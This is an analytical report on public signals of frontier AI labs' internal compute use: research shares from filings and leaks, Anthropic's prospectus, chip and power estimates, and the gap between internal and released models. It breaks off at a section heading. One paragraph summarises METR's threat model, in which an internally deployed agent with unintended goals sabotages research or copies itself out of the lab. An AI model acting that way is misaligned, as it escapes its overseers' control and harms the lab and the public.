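# Public signals of how much frontier AI capability labs keep for internal use

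## What is being estimated, and what makes a signal reliable

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They own or rent very large numbers of specialised chips and divide the computing power ("compute") between research on future models and running current models for customers. They also use some models internally before outsiders can, and a few of those models never go on sale. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic described an unreleased system called Model 2. Its staff use the system "heavily" for coding and other work, and it does not intend to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

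Labs rarely publish how they divide their compute or how far ahead their in-house models are, and they have commercial reasons not to. A breakdown of compute could alert competitors to a new training run long before the resulting model appears. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that news of a big shift towards internal use might also push rivals into the same shift. Outsiders therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as company accounts, electricity supply, prices, release dates and job advertisements.

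Those traces bear on two quantities that people often confuse. The research share is the fraction of a lab's compute that goes to research rather than to serving customers. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the best model a lab uses internally and the best it offers the public.

Halden, an invented lab, has computing capacity equal to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 100,000 H100-equivalents, a common unit for adding up different chips. In its first year it has few customers, so it puts 85,000 H100-equivalents into research. It also needs publicity, so it releases each model the week training ends. Its research share is 85% and its capability gap is close to zero. Two years later, most of the same chips serve a hit product, leaving 20,000 H100-equivalents for research. But Halden now has a model so good at breaking into computer systems that it refuses to sell it,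 though its own engineers use it every day. Its research share has dropped to 20% and its capability gap is large.

A compute total can reveal little about which models are using the compute, as an episode at OpenAI shows. On 7 August 2026 the company put extra security restrictions on Astra, one of its newest models. Over the following week the chips assigned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Researchers moved to other models, and that made up about 85% of the drop. Total compute in the workloads OpenAI analysed hardly changed.

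### The research share

Written out, the research share is:

$$\frac{\text{final training} + \text{experiments} + \text{internal inference}}{\text{final training} + \text{experiments} + \text{internal inference} + \text{customer inference}}$$

Final training is the run that produces a named model. It accounted for less than a quarter of research compute spending at each of the three companies that Denain and Wu (2026) examined in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Most of the rest goes to experiments in a broad sense: smaller trial runs, tests of ideas before the lab commits to them, the generation of artificial training data, and whole models that are never released. The line between final training and experiments is not always clear. The research organisation Epoch AI could not establish how OpenAI distinguished "training" from "research" in its 2024 spending,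 so it added them together. This does not affect the research share, because both count as research compute.

Customer inference means running a trained model to answer outside users, whether they pay or not. The boundary is unclear when another company runs the model. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models in its own products, and Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI's inference spending presumably leaves that out. Counting it would lower the research share.

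The research share also depends on whether it is measured in dollars or calculations, because chips reach different fractions of their theoretical speed (their utilisation) on different work. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to waste more chip time than final training runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Suppose a lab gives 60% of its chips to research at 20% utilisation and 40% to customers at 30%. The research share is then 60% by chips and 50% by calculations. A forecaster who compares one lab's share of dollars with another's share of calculations could mistake a difference in units for a difference in allocation.

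Internal inference is the hardest part of the formula to measure, and it is growing very fast. It means running a model for the lab's own staff or for automated research agents, which work through long tasks on their own, writing code and launching jobs. Until recently, a forecaster could have ignored it. In OpenAI's research organisation, the total running time of agents stayed below total human working time until June 2026. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and its median researcher was using over $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay. Emberson estimates in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the dollar value of this use has recently doubled about every month.

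Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that labs report their compute by use, with internal inference separate from external deployment. They expect sorting the uses to be the main practical difficulty. For example, an agent might write some code, launch a small training run and read the result. The agent's own output is internal inference and the run is an experiment, but a lab could easily log both as one job. An agent that writes practice problems for the next model is doing inference and producing training data at once. Reinforcement learning consists largely of a model generating attempts, which is also inference. These mix-ups don't change the research share, because all the categories involved count as research.

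Some compute is hard to classify as either research or customer use. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots* reports the company's own count that nearly 98% of its employees use Codex, its coding agent. When a company lawyer runs Codex, the compute is neither doing research nor serving a customer. Researchers' agents may also do work for the customer side, since OpenAI's list of agent task types puts serving models under the same heading as training runs. Usage counts may also record staff as customers when they use the public product. If a tenth of a lab's compute is ambiguous in these ways, the research share can change by up to ten percentage points depending on who classifies it. That matters for a company like OpenAI, whose 2025 compute was roughly half research and half inference by Epoch AI's estimate.

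AI systems can also be doing much of a lab's research even when internal inference uses a small share of its compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of fast AI progress, has the leading company spend only 5–10% of its compute on running its automated researchers and 35% on their experiments. Anyone watching only for a surge in internal inference would miss most of the shift to automated research.

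### The capability gap

Researchers differ on which models count as internal. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the company that develops it. Charnock and colleagues prefer to count any model that does sensitive work inside a lab, such as AI research or maintaining training infrastructure, even if customers can buy it too. Their definition is better suited to estimating the capability gap, because a lab can get more out of the same model than its customers can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) includes released models that staff run with enhanced abilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. A lab can also let a model spend far more compute on each problem than a customer would pay for.

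People state the gap in three ways. One is time, measured as the number of months the public must wait for a model as good as the best one in-house. This is close to the release lag, the time from a model's first internal use to its general release, but the two differ when a model is never released. Model 2, for example, has no release date, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* relates that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes it as only "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", an earlier Anthropic model. A later public model could therefore overtake Model 2 even if Model 2 is never released.

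Another unit is points on a benchmark, a standard test of ability. Epoch AI uses both units to track a comparable gap, between open-weight models (which anyone can download) and the best closed ones. An earlier estimate put the gap at three months, or about 7 points on Epoch's index of overall capability. Since January 2026 it has averaged four months, or 8 points. The gap grew by a third in months but by a seventh in points. These averages are rounded, so the exact ratio of points to months is unreliable, but there is no reason to expect it to stay fixed, because the same number of months covers more ability when models improve faster.

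The remaining measure is how much faster a lab does research with its internal model than it would with the public one. This can stay flat while test scores climb. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 alongside Claude Mythos 5.1, it reported the strongest overall cyber abilities of any models it had released, but in the same document it judged Fable 5.1's effect on the pace of its own AI research to be in line with existing trends. Individual productivity is also a poor proxy for research speed. Charnock and colleagues cite an average fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported from Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model. Yet according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the August risk report did not put the company's research at even twice the speed it would have without AI. Chan and colleagues give a likely reason for such mismatches. If one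 step still depends on people, such as choosing which research direction to follow, AI can take over nearly everything else without speeding up the whole process by much. Automating that last step could then speed up research a lot, even if the change looks minor.

### Why forecasters want both numbers

Forecasters usually extrapolate from the scores of public models, which may understate what already exists. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes how, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the company also had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the most prestigious mathematics competition, and that it planned to withhold this model for months. A trend line through public releases would have dated that ability too late.

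Internal models may also speed up the building of their successors. This would link the two quantities, because a given amount of research compute should yield more progress when a better model helps direct it. Delaney and Acharya argue that this gives labs a motive to hold such models back, since selling them would give competitors the same help. If they are right, the capability gap could widen just as AI becomes most useful for research. The size of the effect is uncertain. OpenAI does not expect overall progress to rise as fast as its figures for agent use and code written, and it names compute supply as one limit.

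The timing of internal use also matters for safety. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, criticises safety policies that centre on testing a model just before release. Such testing suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and toys, but a powerful model can do harm earlier. Thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and an agent with unintended goals can sabotage research or copy itself out of the company while staff are using it. Theft is the hardest of these to undo, and a lab still has to guard the model file after it stops using the model. METR accepts that testing before release is probably necessary and that secrecy gives some protection against theft. It recommends testing before widespread internal use and telling the public how the lab handles unreleased models. If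 METR is right, the date that matters for risk comes well before launch, and outsiders usually have to estimate it.

### What makes a trace informative

A signal should change an estimate only if it would look different when the quantity is high than when it is low. Suppose 30 of 100 labs have a large capability gap and 70 have a small one, and a forecaster can't tell which kind she is looking at. Executives hint at astonishing things to come at 90% of the labs in each group, or 27 of the 30 and 63 of the 70. Hearing a hint therefore leaves her estimate at 27 out of 90, the same 30% she started with. Now suppose 18 of the 30 publish a test result from an unreleased model far beyond anything they sell, and only 7 of the 70 do. A lab that publishes such a result has a large gap with probability 18 out of 25, or 72%. Not publishing one is also informative, because the probability for those labs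 falls to 12 out of 75, or 16%.

How useful a signal is depends on the quantity being estimated. A large chip order is good evidence about a lab's total compute. By itself, though, it is almost no evidence about how the lab divides that compute between research and other uses, because growing labs buy chips whether their research share is high or low.

Real signals don't come with percentages, so a forecaster has to judge them by qualities such as directness, timeliness, coverage and resistance to distortion.

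A signal is more direct when fewer assumptions separate it from the quantity being estimated. Epoch AI based its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 research compute on press reports of a cost spread over "multiple years" at $1 billion a year. Epoch AI assumed two years, which gave $2 billion, but three years would have given $3 billion. Each such assumption widens the range of true values consistent with the same published number.

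Many of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose are lagging indicators, which register automation only after it has happened. In one summer, OpenAI's agents went from less total running time than its researchers to about three times as much. Annual accounts would reduce that change to one average and report it months late.

A signal's coverage is the set of labs it describes. Two of the three companies in Denain and Wu's comparison, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute because they were listing their shares in Hong Kong. They spent $141 million and $216 million on it over roughly a year, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024, so their spending patterns may not hold for frontier labs. Chan and colleagues warn that even when several labs publish a figure under the same name, they may define the categories differently.

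The last test, resistance to distortion, depends on who produced the number and what they gain by distorting it. OpenAI sells Codex, so it benefits from reporting that nearly all its staff rely on it. Chan and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that companies fearing government intervention will understate how much of their research AI does. The same lab could have reason to overstate its use in a sales document and understate it in a filing to a regulator. A claim that a lab would publish whether or not it was true is no better evidence than the executives' hints. A statement that goes against the lab's interests deserves more weight, though these aren't always easy to identify. When Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, it looked like an admission against interest, but a sceptic could call it advertising for a powerful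 product.

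## Company accounts and investor filings

Labs rent most of their computing power, and the bills appear in their accounts. Outsiders saw the accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic only through leaks to journalists until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus an American company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai had already published prospectuses. All of these documents are much better evidence about the research share than about the capability gap, because a training run costs the same whether the lab sells the model or keeps it in-house.

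### Where compute appears in the accounts

An income statement sets a company's revenue for a period against its costs. Cost of revenue is what the company spends to deliver the things it has sold, which for an AI lab mostly means running models for customers. Research and development (R&D) expense covers work on future products. If a lab lists the compute inside each, the research share is easy to calculate:

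$$\text{research share} = \frac{\text{compute in R\&D expense}}{\text{compute in R\&D expense} + \text{compute in cost of revenue}}$$

According to figures Epoch AI took from MiniMax's prospectus, the company spent $142 million on R&D compute and $38 million on inference compute in the first nine months of 2025. R&D made up 79% of the combined $180 million.

Many accounts are less helpful, so analysts work backwards from the gross margin, the fraction of revenue left after cost of revenue. A lab with $4.5 billion of revenue and a 40% gross margin has a cost of revenue of $2.7 billion. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's customer inference for 2025 this way. The method assumes all $2.7 billion is compute. Cost of revenue can also include customer support, payment fees and the engineers who keep a service running, so the method tends to overstate inference and understate the research share.

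Even an explicit split depends on how the company classifies its costs. Suppose that Halden, the invented lab, spends $10 billion a year on compute: $5 billion on training and experiments, $1 billion on internal inference, $3 billion on paying customers and $1 billion on free users. Its true research share is 60%, but accounting choices could change the reported share without any change in how the chips are used. If Halden booked free use as a marketing cost, because free users sometimes become paying ones, a comparison of R&D ($6 billion) with cost of revenue ($3 billion) would give a research share of 67%. If it booked free use as research, because the conversations help to train new models, the share would be 70%. If its staff used the same servers as its customers and it booked the whole cost of those servers as cost of revenue, the share would be 50%.

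Sales through cloud companies create a similar problem. Customers can buy Anthropic's Claude models directly or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a cloud company runs a lab's model on its own chips and pays the lab a royalty, the lab's accounts omit the cost of serving those customers. If the lab instead records the full sale and pays the cloud company for hosting, its accounts include that cost, possibly mixed with a sales commission. Prices may also differ from ordinary market prices. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the same three companies supply Anthropic with compute, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it.

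Rented chips are also easier to trace in a lab's accounts than owned ones. A rental fee appears in the period when the lab uses the chips, while the cost of a purchased chip is spread over several years as depreciation, often on a different line. Denain and Wu note that Z.ai's R&D compute figure covers only fees to outside providers, although the company also owns and leases some equipment. Anthropic's accounts may become harder to read for the same reason. It began signing leases for Anthropic Direct, its programme of dedicated data centres, around the end of September 2026. American accounting rules treat some leases much like purchases on credit, so part of their cost counts as interest. Anthropic's reported compute spending could therefore grow more slowly than the amount of compute it uses.

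### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic reports its computing costs as a single operating expense called compute and infrastructure. This expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue over the same six months was $16.286 billion, and the operating loss was $693 million. Of the $80.7 billion net loss, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge for changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, so the net loss does not indicate compute spending.

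The first amendment to the filing, on 2 November, added third-quarter figures. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that quotes the amended filing, gives compute and infrastructure expense of $9.863 billion for that quarter and $18.808 billion for the first nine months of the year. Subtracting one total from another gives the figures for most of the other quarters.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
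|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.163bn | $2.334bn | $0.50 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.382bn | $2.047bn | $0.68 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.731bn | about $3.4bn | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.555bn | about $5.6bn | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.956bn | $9.863bn | $1.72 |

These lines combine research with customer inference, but the early ones still give a rough minimum for research's share. A lab seldom spends more on serving customers than it earns from them, so any compute spending above its revenue is probably for research. In the first half of 2025 the excess was $1.17 billion, so research made up at least 50% of the compute bill, though heavy free use would weaken this bound. The totals become less informative about how a lab uses its chips as it becomes profitable. By 2026 revenue exceeded the whole compute bill, so the same reasoning gives no lower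 bound.

Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute doesn't show how much compute the company keeps for internal use. Anthropic tells investors that it wants to improve the ratio, but Sacra notes that it is not a gross margin, because it includes compute used for more than serving customers. A forecaster could easily have mistaken the ratio's fall in the third quarter for a new push into research, but Anthropic blamed the fall in its margins mainly on expensive compute it had bought at short notice.

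*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) is the main source for how the company's compute spending divides between R&D and serving customers. Of the $8.945 billion total, "less than a third estimated" went to serving customers, which leaves more than two-thirds, or at least $5.96 billion, for R&D. The total comes from accounts filed with the regulator, but the split is an estimate that depends on how one allocates shared servers, free users and the lab's own use of its models.

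A second figure from the prospectus fits this split. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* highlights a margin of 85%. This can't be the operating margin, since Anthropic made an operating loss over the half-year, or the margin after all compute costs, which is only 45%. It is most likely the margin on serving customers. In that case, serving them cost 15% of revenue, or $2.4 billion, which is under a third of the compute bill (27%, or 31% if the margin refers to the second quarter alone). The two reports may well draw on the same passage of the filing, so this shows the figures are consistent but doesn't independently confirm the split.

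In June 2026, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, inferred from compute data that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter. On the revenue that Anthropic later reported, this implies a cost of revenue of $6.5 billion, more than the company's entire compute bill for the quarter, including research. Unless Anthropic has very large serving costs other than compute, PitchBook had either counted research compute as a cost of serving customers or expected a much larger compute bill.

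The income statement does not list internal inference separately. The closest figure is one that Anthropic published separately in September. AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its R&D compute in the week of 13–20 July, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports. If research is 67% to 73% of the total, this is 8% or 9% of all Anthropic's compute. The category may not match internal inference very well, because it could include experiments that agents launched and leave out ordinary use of Claude by staff. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will give outside evaluators access to monitor such figures, which would make later ones more credible than a single week's snapshot.

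### Research shares compared

Epoch AI has made comparable estimates for other labs and for earlier years.

| Lab and period | Research compute | Customer inference | Research share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | $2bn | 71% | Press reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | about 50% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 60% | Press reports |
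| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | over $5.9bn | under $3.0bn | over 67% | Filed total, estimated split |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142m | $38m | 79% | Prospectus |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183m | $9m | 95% | Prospectus |

Z.ai has the highest research share in the table but one of the smallest research budgets. Its revenue for the half-year was only $27 million, so it had few customers to serve. Anthropic spent more than 30 times as much on research compute in the first half of 2026, but its research share was much lower. A high share is therefore weak evidence that a lab does a lot of research, since it may only reflect low sales.

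Research spending can also grow while its share of compute spending falls. In testimony that Epoch AI cites, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its compute spending for 2026 at $50 billion. That is triple the 2025 amount, which implies about $17 billion in 2025. Research's half of that is over $8 billion, up from $5 billion in 2024, even though its share fell by around 20 percentage points.

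OpenAI's accounts have also leaked. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes an audited statement for 2025 that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. It showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs, or roughly $17 billion, went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier, as did about 81% of the cost of revenue. The $17 billion figure agrees with Brockman's testimony, but the match may be partly luck, because OpenAI also buys compute from other companies and pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. Cost of revenue can include that revenue share as well as hosting bills, so an analyst who treats all payments to Microsoft as compute would overstate customer inference.

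### Checking the leaks against the filing

Before October 2026, almost everything outsiders knew about Anthropic's finances came from leaked documents and unnamed sources. Anthropic's prospectus lets readers check how accurate that information was. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* compiled press figures before the filing, including second-quarter projections that Anthropic had shared with investors. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) recorded Bloomberg's third-quarter figures a few days before Anthropic published its own.

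| Figure | Press report | Filed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.5bn (projection) | $4.585bn | −2% |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.8bn | $4.731bn | +1% |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $10.9bn (projection) | $11.555bn | −6% |
| Operating profit, second quarter of 2026 | $559m (projection) | $974m | −43% |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8bn | $16.956bn | −1% |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter of 2026 | 11% | 15% | −4 points |

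Leaked figures became more accurate as the accounts were finalized. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August Bloomberg had seen investor documents showing revenue of $4.73 billion in the first quarter and "more than $11.5 billion" in the second. Both figures match the filing.

Revenue was consistently close, but profit was much less so. Profit is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either one can exceed the profit itself. Profit also depends on definitions. Anthropic's adjusted margin leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable charges, and a source who treated those items differently would get a different figure from the same accounts. Reports about compute have the same weakness because they depend on how the source categorized costs.

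The leaked compute total for 2025 is nevertheless consistent with Anthropic's filing. Epoch AI's two figures add up to $6.8 billion. Anthropic reported $4.381 billion for the first nine months, which leaves about $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter. The bill was $2.0 billion in the third quarter and $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so $2.4 billion is about what one would expect. Any fourth-quarter amount between those two would put the full year between $6.4 billion and $7.8 billion.

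The leaked split is harder to believe, or at least harder to compare with the 2026 one. A 40% gross margin means Anthropic spent 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers in 2025, while the reported split for the first half of 2026 implies about 18 cents at most. If the 40% margin had applied evenly through 2025, customer inference would have risen from 30% of the compute bill in the first half to about 50% in the last quarter. The research share would have fallen from 70% to about 50%, then averaged more than 67% over the next six months.

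Serving might have become that much cheaper through better software, better chips or a shift towards more profitable products. It seems at least as likely that the two figures differ in what they include, such as free users or payments to cloud partners. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative" because second-hand reports rarely make the accounting clear. The move from 60% to over 67% is therefore not reliable evidence that Anthropic shifted its chips towards research.

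### Why a share of dollars is not a share of computation

Accounts record money, and the amount of computation that a dollar buys varies a lot. Denain and Wu had to convert between the two in order to price training runs, using this formula:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{number of calculations}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

The denominator is the number of calculations one chip actually performs in an hour. Suppose a run requires 3 × 10²⁴ calculations on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ per second, the figure Denain and Wu use for Nvidia's H800. At 25% utilisation, the run takes 3.4 million chip-hours and costs $6.7 million at $2 per chip-hour. At 10% utilisation, it costs $16.9 million.

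Denain and Wu assume a chip price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They assume 15% to 35% utilisation for the initial training on large bodies of text. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix, which shows how imprecisely people outside the labs know these values. Even with the higher range, a dollar spent on initial training at the lowest price and highest utilisation buys 14 times as many calculations as a dollar spent on reinforcement learning at the highest price and lowest utilisation.

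Anthropic's third-quarter accounts show how higher prices can raise spending on compute. Its compute bill rose by 78% from the second quarter, to $9.863 billion, of which $5 billion was for compute under short-term commitments. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes Anthropic as saying that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. Anthropic hasn't published the price difference. If short-term compute cost twice as much, the $5 billion would have bought what $2.5 billion buys at long-term prices. If the second quarter also included no short-term compute, the amount of compute Anthropic bought would have risen by 33%.

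A premium like this can also distort the research share if research and customer service don't use the expensive chips in equal proportion. Suppose that a lab trains its models on $6 billion of long-term compute and serves a surge of customers with $4 billion of short-term compute at double the price. Research then accounts for 60% of the spending but 75% of the chips. If the lab instead rented chips at short notice for a training run, the spending figures would overstate research's share of the chips. Accounts seldom show which contracts were used for research and which for customers.

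How much such errors matter depends on what the forecaster wants to know. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI itself was responsible for 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that faster researchers need more experiments to test their ideas, so Anthropic would have had good reason to increase its research compute at the same time. Allowing for that brings AI's part below 50%. One model that Tadepalli uses, from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, makes software progress proportional to

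$$\text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

In this model, estimating the research share at 50% when it is really 70% understates research compute by a factor of 1.4 but the rate of progress by a factor of only 1.16. If the same mistake is made every year, it doesn't affect the growth rate. Growth in total spending matters more. Anthropic's compute spending has been rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. With labour and the research share unchanged, a fourfold rise in spending, adjusted for prices, would speed up progress by a factor of 1.87. For forecasting progress, the exact split therefore matters less than how much of the extra spending went on higher prices.

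### Final training runs and the rest of research

Outsiders can often estimate what it cost to train a released model from its size and the amount of data, but that cost is only part of a lab's spending on research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. OpenAI spent roughly $500 million of its $5 billion on the runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5.

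Denain and Wu calculated the Chinese labs' percentages by comparing the R&D compute spending in each prospectus with the estimated cost of the models that the lab released over a window starting one quarter later, since labs pay for a model months before it comes out. MiniMax's percentage depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Its training cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, and the middle estimate of $18 million is about 40% of MiniMax's spending on final training for its 2025 models. Without the Hailuo models, the percentage falls to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the calculation removes Hailuo's training runs but not the research behind them.

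The totals behind these percentages also need care. Denain and Wu give MiniMax's R&D compute as $141 million for the four quarters to September 2025, while Epoch AI's other table gives $142 million for the last three of those quarters. Both figures are unlikely to be right unless MiniMax spent almost nothing on R&D compute in the last quarter of 2024. For Z.ai, the two sources imply a steep but possible increase, from $33 million in the second half of 2024 to $183 million in the next six months. If the periods are mislabelled, the final-training percentages could change, but the research shares wouldn't, provided that both compute figures for a lab cover the same months.

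Denain and Wu expected labs behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final runs, because they can copy what already works and skip some of the experiments. MiniMax's spending fits that expectation but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Forecasters can use these ratios to estimate a lab's research compute from the cost of its final runs, but the range is wide. If the final runs cost $1 billion, MiniMax's ratio implies $4.4 billion of research compute and OpenAI's implies $10.4 billion. Even this range is much better than assuming $1 billion. The accounts are also limited as evidence of the capability gap, because they don't separate spending on any unreleased models from the rest of the remainder. OpenAI's $4.5 billion of other research spending in 2024 could have paid for a large secret model several times over, but the accounts would look the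 same if it had paid only for small tests.

### How far a forecaster can rely on the accounts

Of these sources, the Chinese prospectuses give the most direct measure of the research share, because they list research compute and serving costs separately. Denain and Wu hoped in March 2026 that share sales by the big American labs would bring more data of this kind. Anthropic's prospectus gave a reliable total, but its income statement reveals less about the split between research and serving than that of a company with a fraction of a percent of its revenue. Leaks are less direct evidence. Anthropic's 2025 figures, for example, reached a journalist through an unnamed source, and the compute bill has to be inferred from a gross margin.

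Filings are slow, though they are getting faster. Anthropic's prospectus appeared almost four months after the end of the half-year it covers, and ten weeks after Bloomberg obtained the second-quarter revenue. Some commentators accused the company of hiding its third-quarter results, because the quarter had ended 26 days before it filed. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely, because that is very little time to prepare statements to the standard of a prospectus. He expected the numbers in the next amendment, and they came within a week. As a listed company, Anthropic must now report every quarter, which should be often enough to show a large change in total compute but not a shift between projects within a quarter.

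Company accounts and investor filings cover frontier labs poorly, and share sales will only partly fix this. OpenAI submitted an IPO filing on 8 June 2026, according to PitchBook, so the public may eventually see its accounts without a leak. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are harder to assess because they sit inside companies that own enormous numbers of chips and use only part of them for frontier AI, as Epoch AI points out. The parent company's investor report can show very high spending on data centres without showing how much of the capacity its lab gets.

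Filed totals are hard to fake because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. However, the cover page of Anthropic's S-1 carries the standard notice that no regulator has vouched for its accuracy, and the third-quarter results are unaudited, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Labs have much more discretion in dividing compute costs between research and customers than in reporting the total. Investors like high gross margins, and a lab can raise its margin by counting servers with unclear uses as research, so any bias in its published split probably exaggerates the research share. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, the reported split and the 85% margin suggest a research share of 67% to 73%. A range of 60% to 75% seems more prudent, extended mostly at the lower end to allow for customer costs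 booked as research.

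## Chips, power and data centre capacity

Analysts estimate a lab's total compute from how much electricity its data centres can draw, which chips they hold and what the lab has ordered. This avoids some of the price distortions in the lab's accounts. The total is needed to calculate the share of compute used for research, but physical evidence reveals very little about how much research uses, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a model or answering customers.

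A more precise estimate of a lab's total compute would still help in working out the share it uses for research. If a reliable leak put OpenAI's research compute at 900,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, that could be anywhere from 41% to 72% of the company's total, for which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

### From gigawatts to chips at OpenAI

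Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) adds up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s on this measure. The speeds come from specification sheets and don't account for utilisation, so a rented chip counts even when it is idle.

OpenAI has reported that the data centres it uses had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI allows for a rounding error of up to 50 megawatts in either direction. It gives a 90% chance that the figures refer to "IT power", the peak draw of the computing equipment alone, rather than the power of the whole facility, which includes cooling and other overheads and is 1.1 to 1.7 times as high. It favours the IT reading partly because the industry usually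 quotes power that way, and partly because the other reading would imply that OpenAI had only just over a million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI finds surprisingly low. The second reason deserves less weight than the first because it means choosing the input to fit the expected answer.

Epoch AI also allows for the true value being between 10% lower and 20% higher than OpenAI's own figure. The adjustments nearly cancel out and leave an estimate of 1,950 megawatts of IT power, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291.

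The next step is to fill that power with chips:

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \sum_{\text{chip types}} \frac{\text{power assigned to the type}}{\text{power per chip}} \times \text{speed relative to an H100}$$

OpenAI doesn't publish its chip mix. Because OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, Epoch AI assumes that the capacity it adds each year has the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling shortly before. Including its share of the server and other equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s. The total depends heavily on the mix, because 1,950 megawatts could power 1.34 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were H100s, or 2.36 million if they were all GB200s. Epoch AI's mix gives 1.74 million. The longer chips take to enter service after appearing in Nvidia's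 sales figures, the fewer Blackwells OpenAI had by December and the lower the true number.

Epoch AI also estimates OpenAI's computing capacity from its spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch uses these totals to estimate the company's annual rate of spending at the end of each year, then divides by the price of running one H100-equivalent for a year. This gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with an interval of 1.14 million to 2.41 million. The spending and power estimates for that date differ by only 6%, which is closer than their wide intervals would suggest. The estimates for the end of 2024 differ by 32% (506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power), which is probably a better guide to the size of the errors.

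Both methods probably leave out Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models, which could raise the total by as much as 25%. If research uses half of the compute OpenAI controls, counting Microsoft's chips as customer inference would lower the research share to as little as 40%.

### Anthropic, by way of a rival

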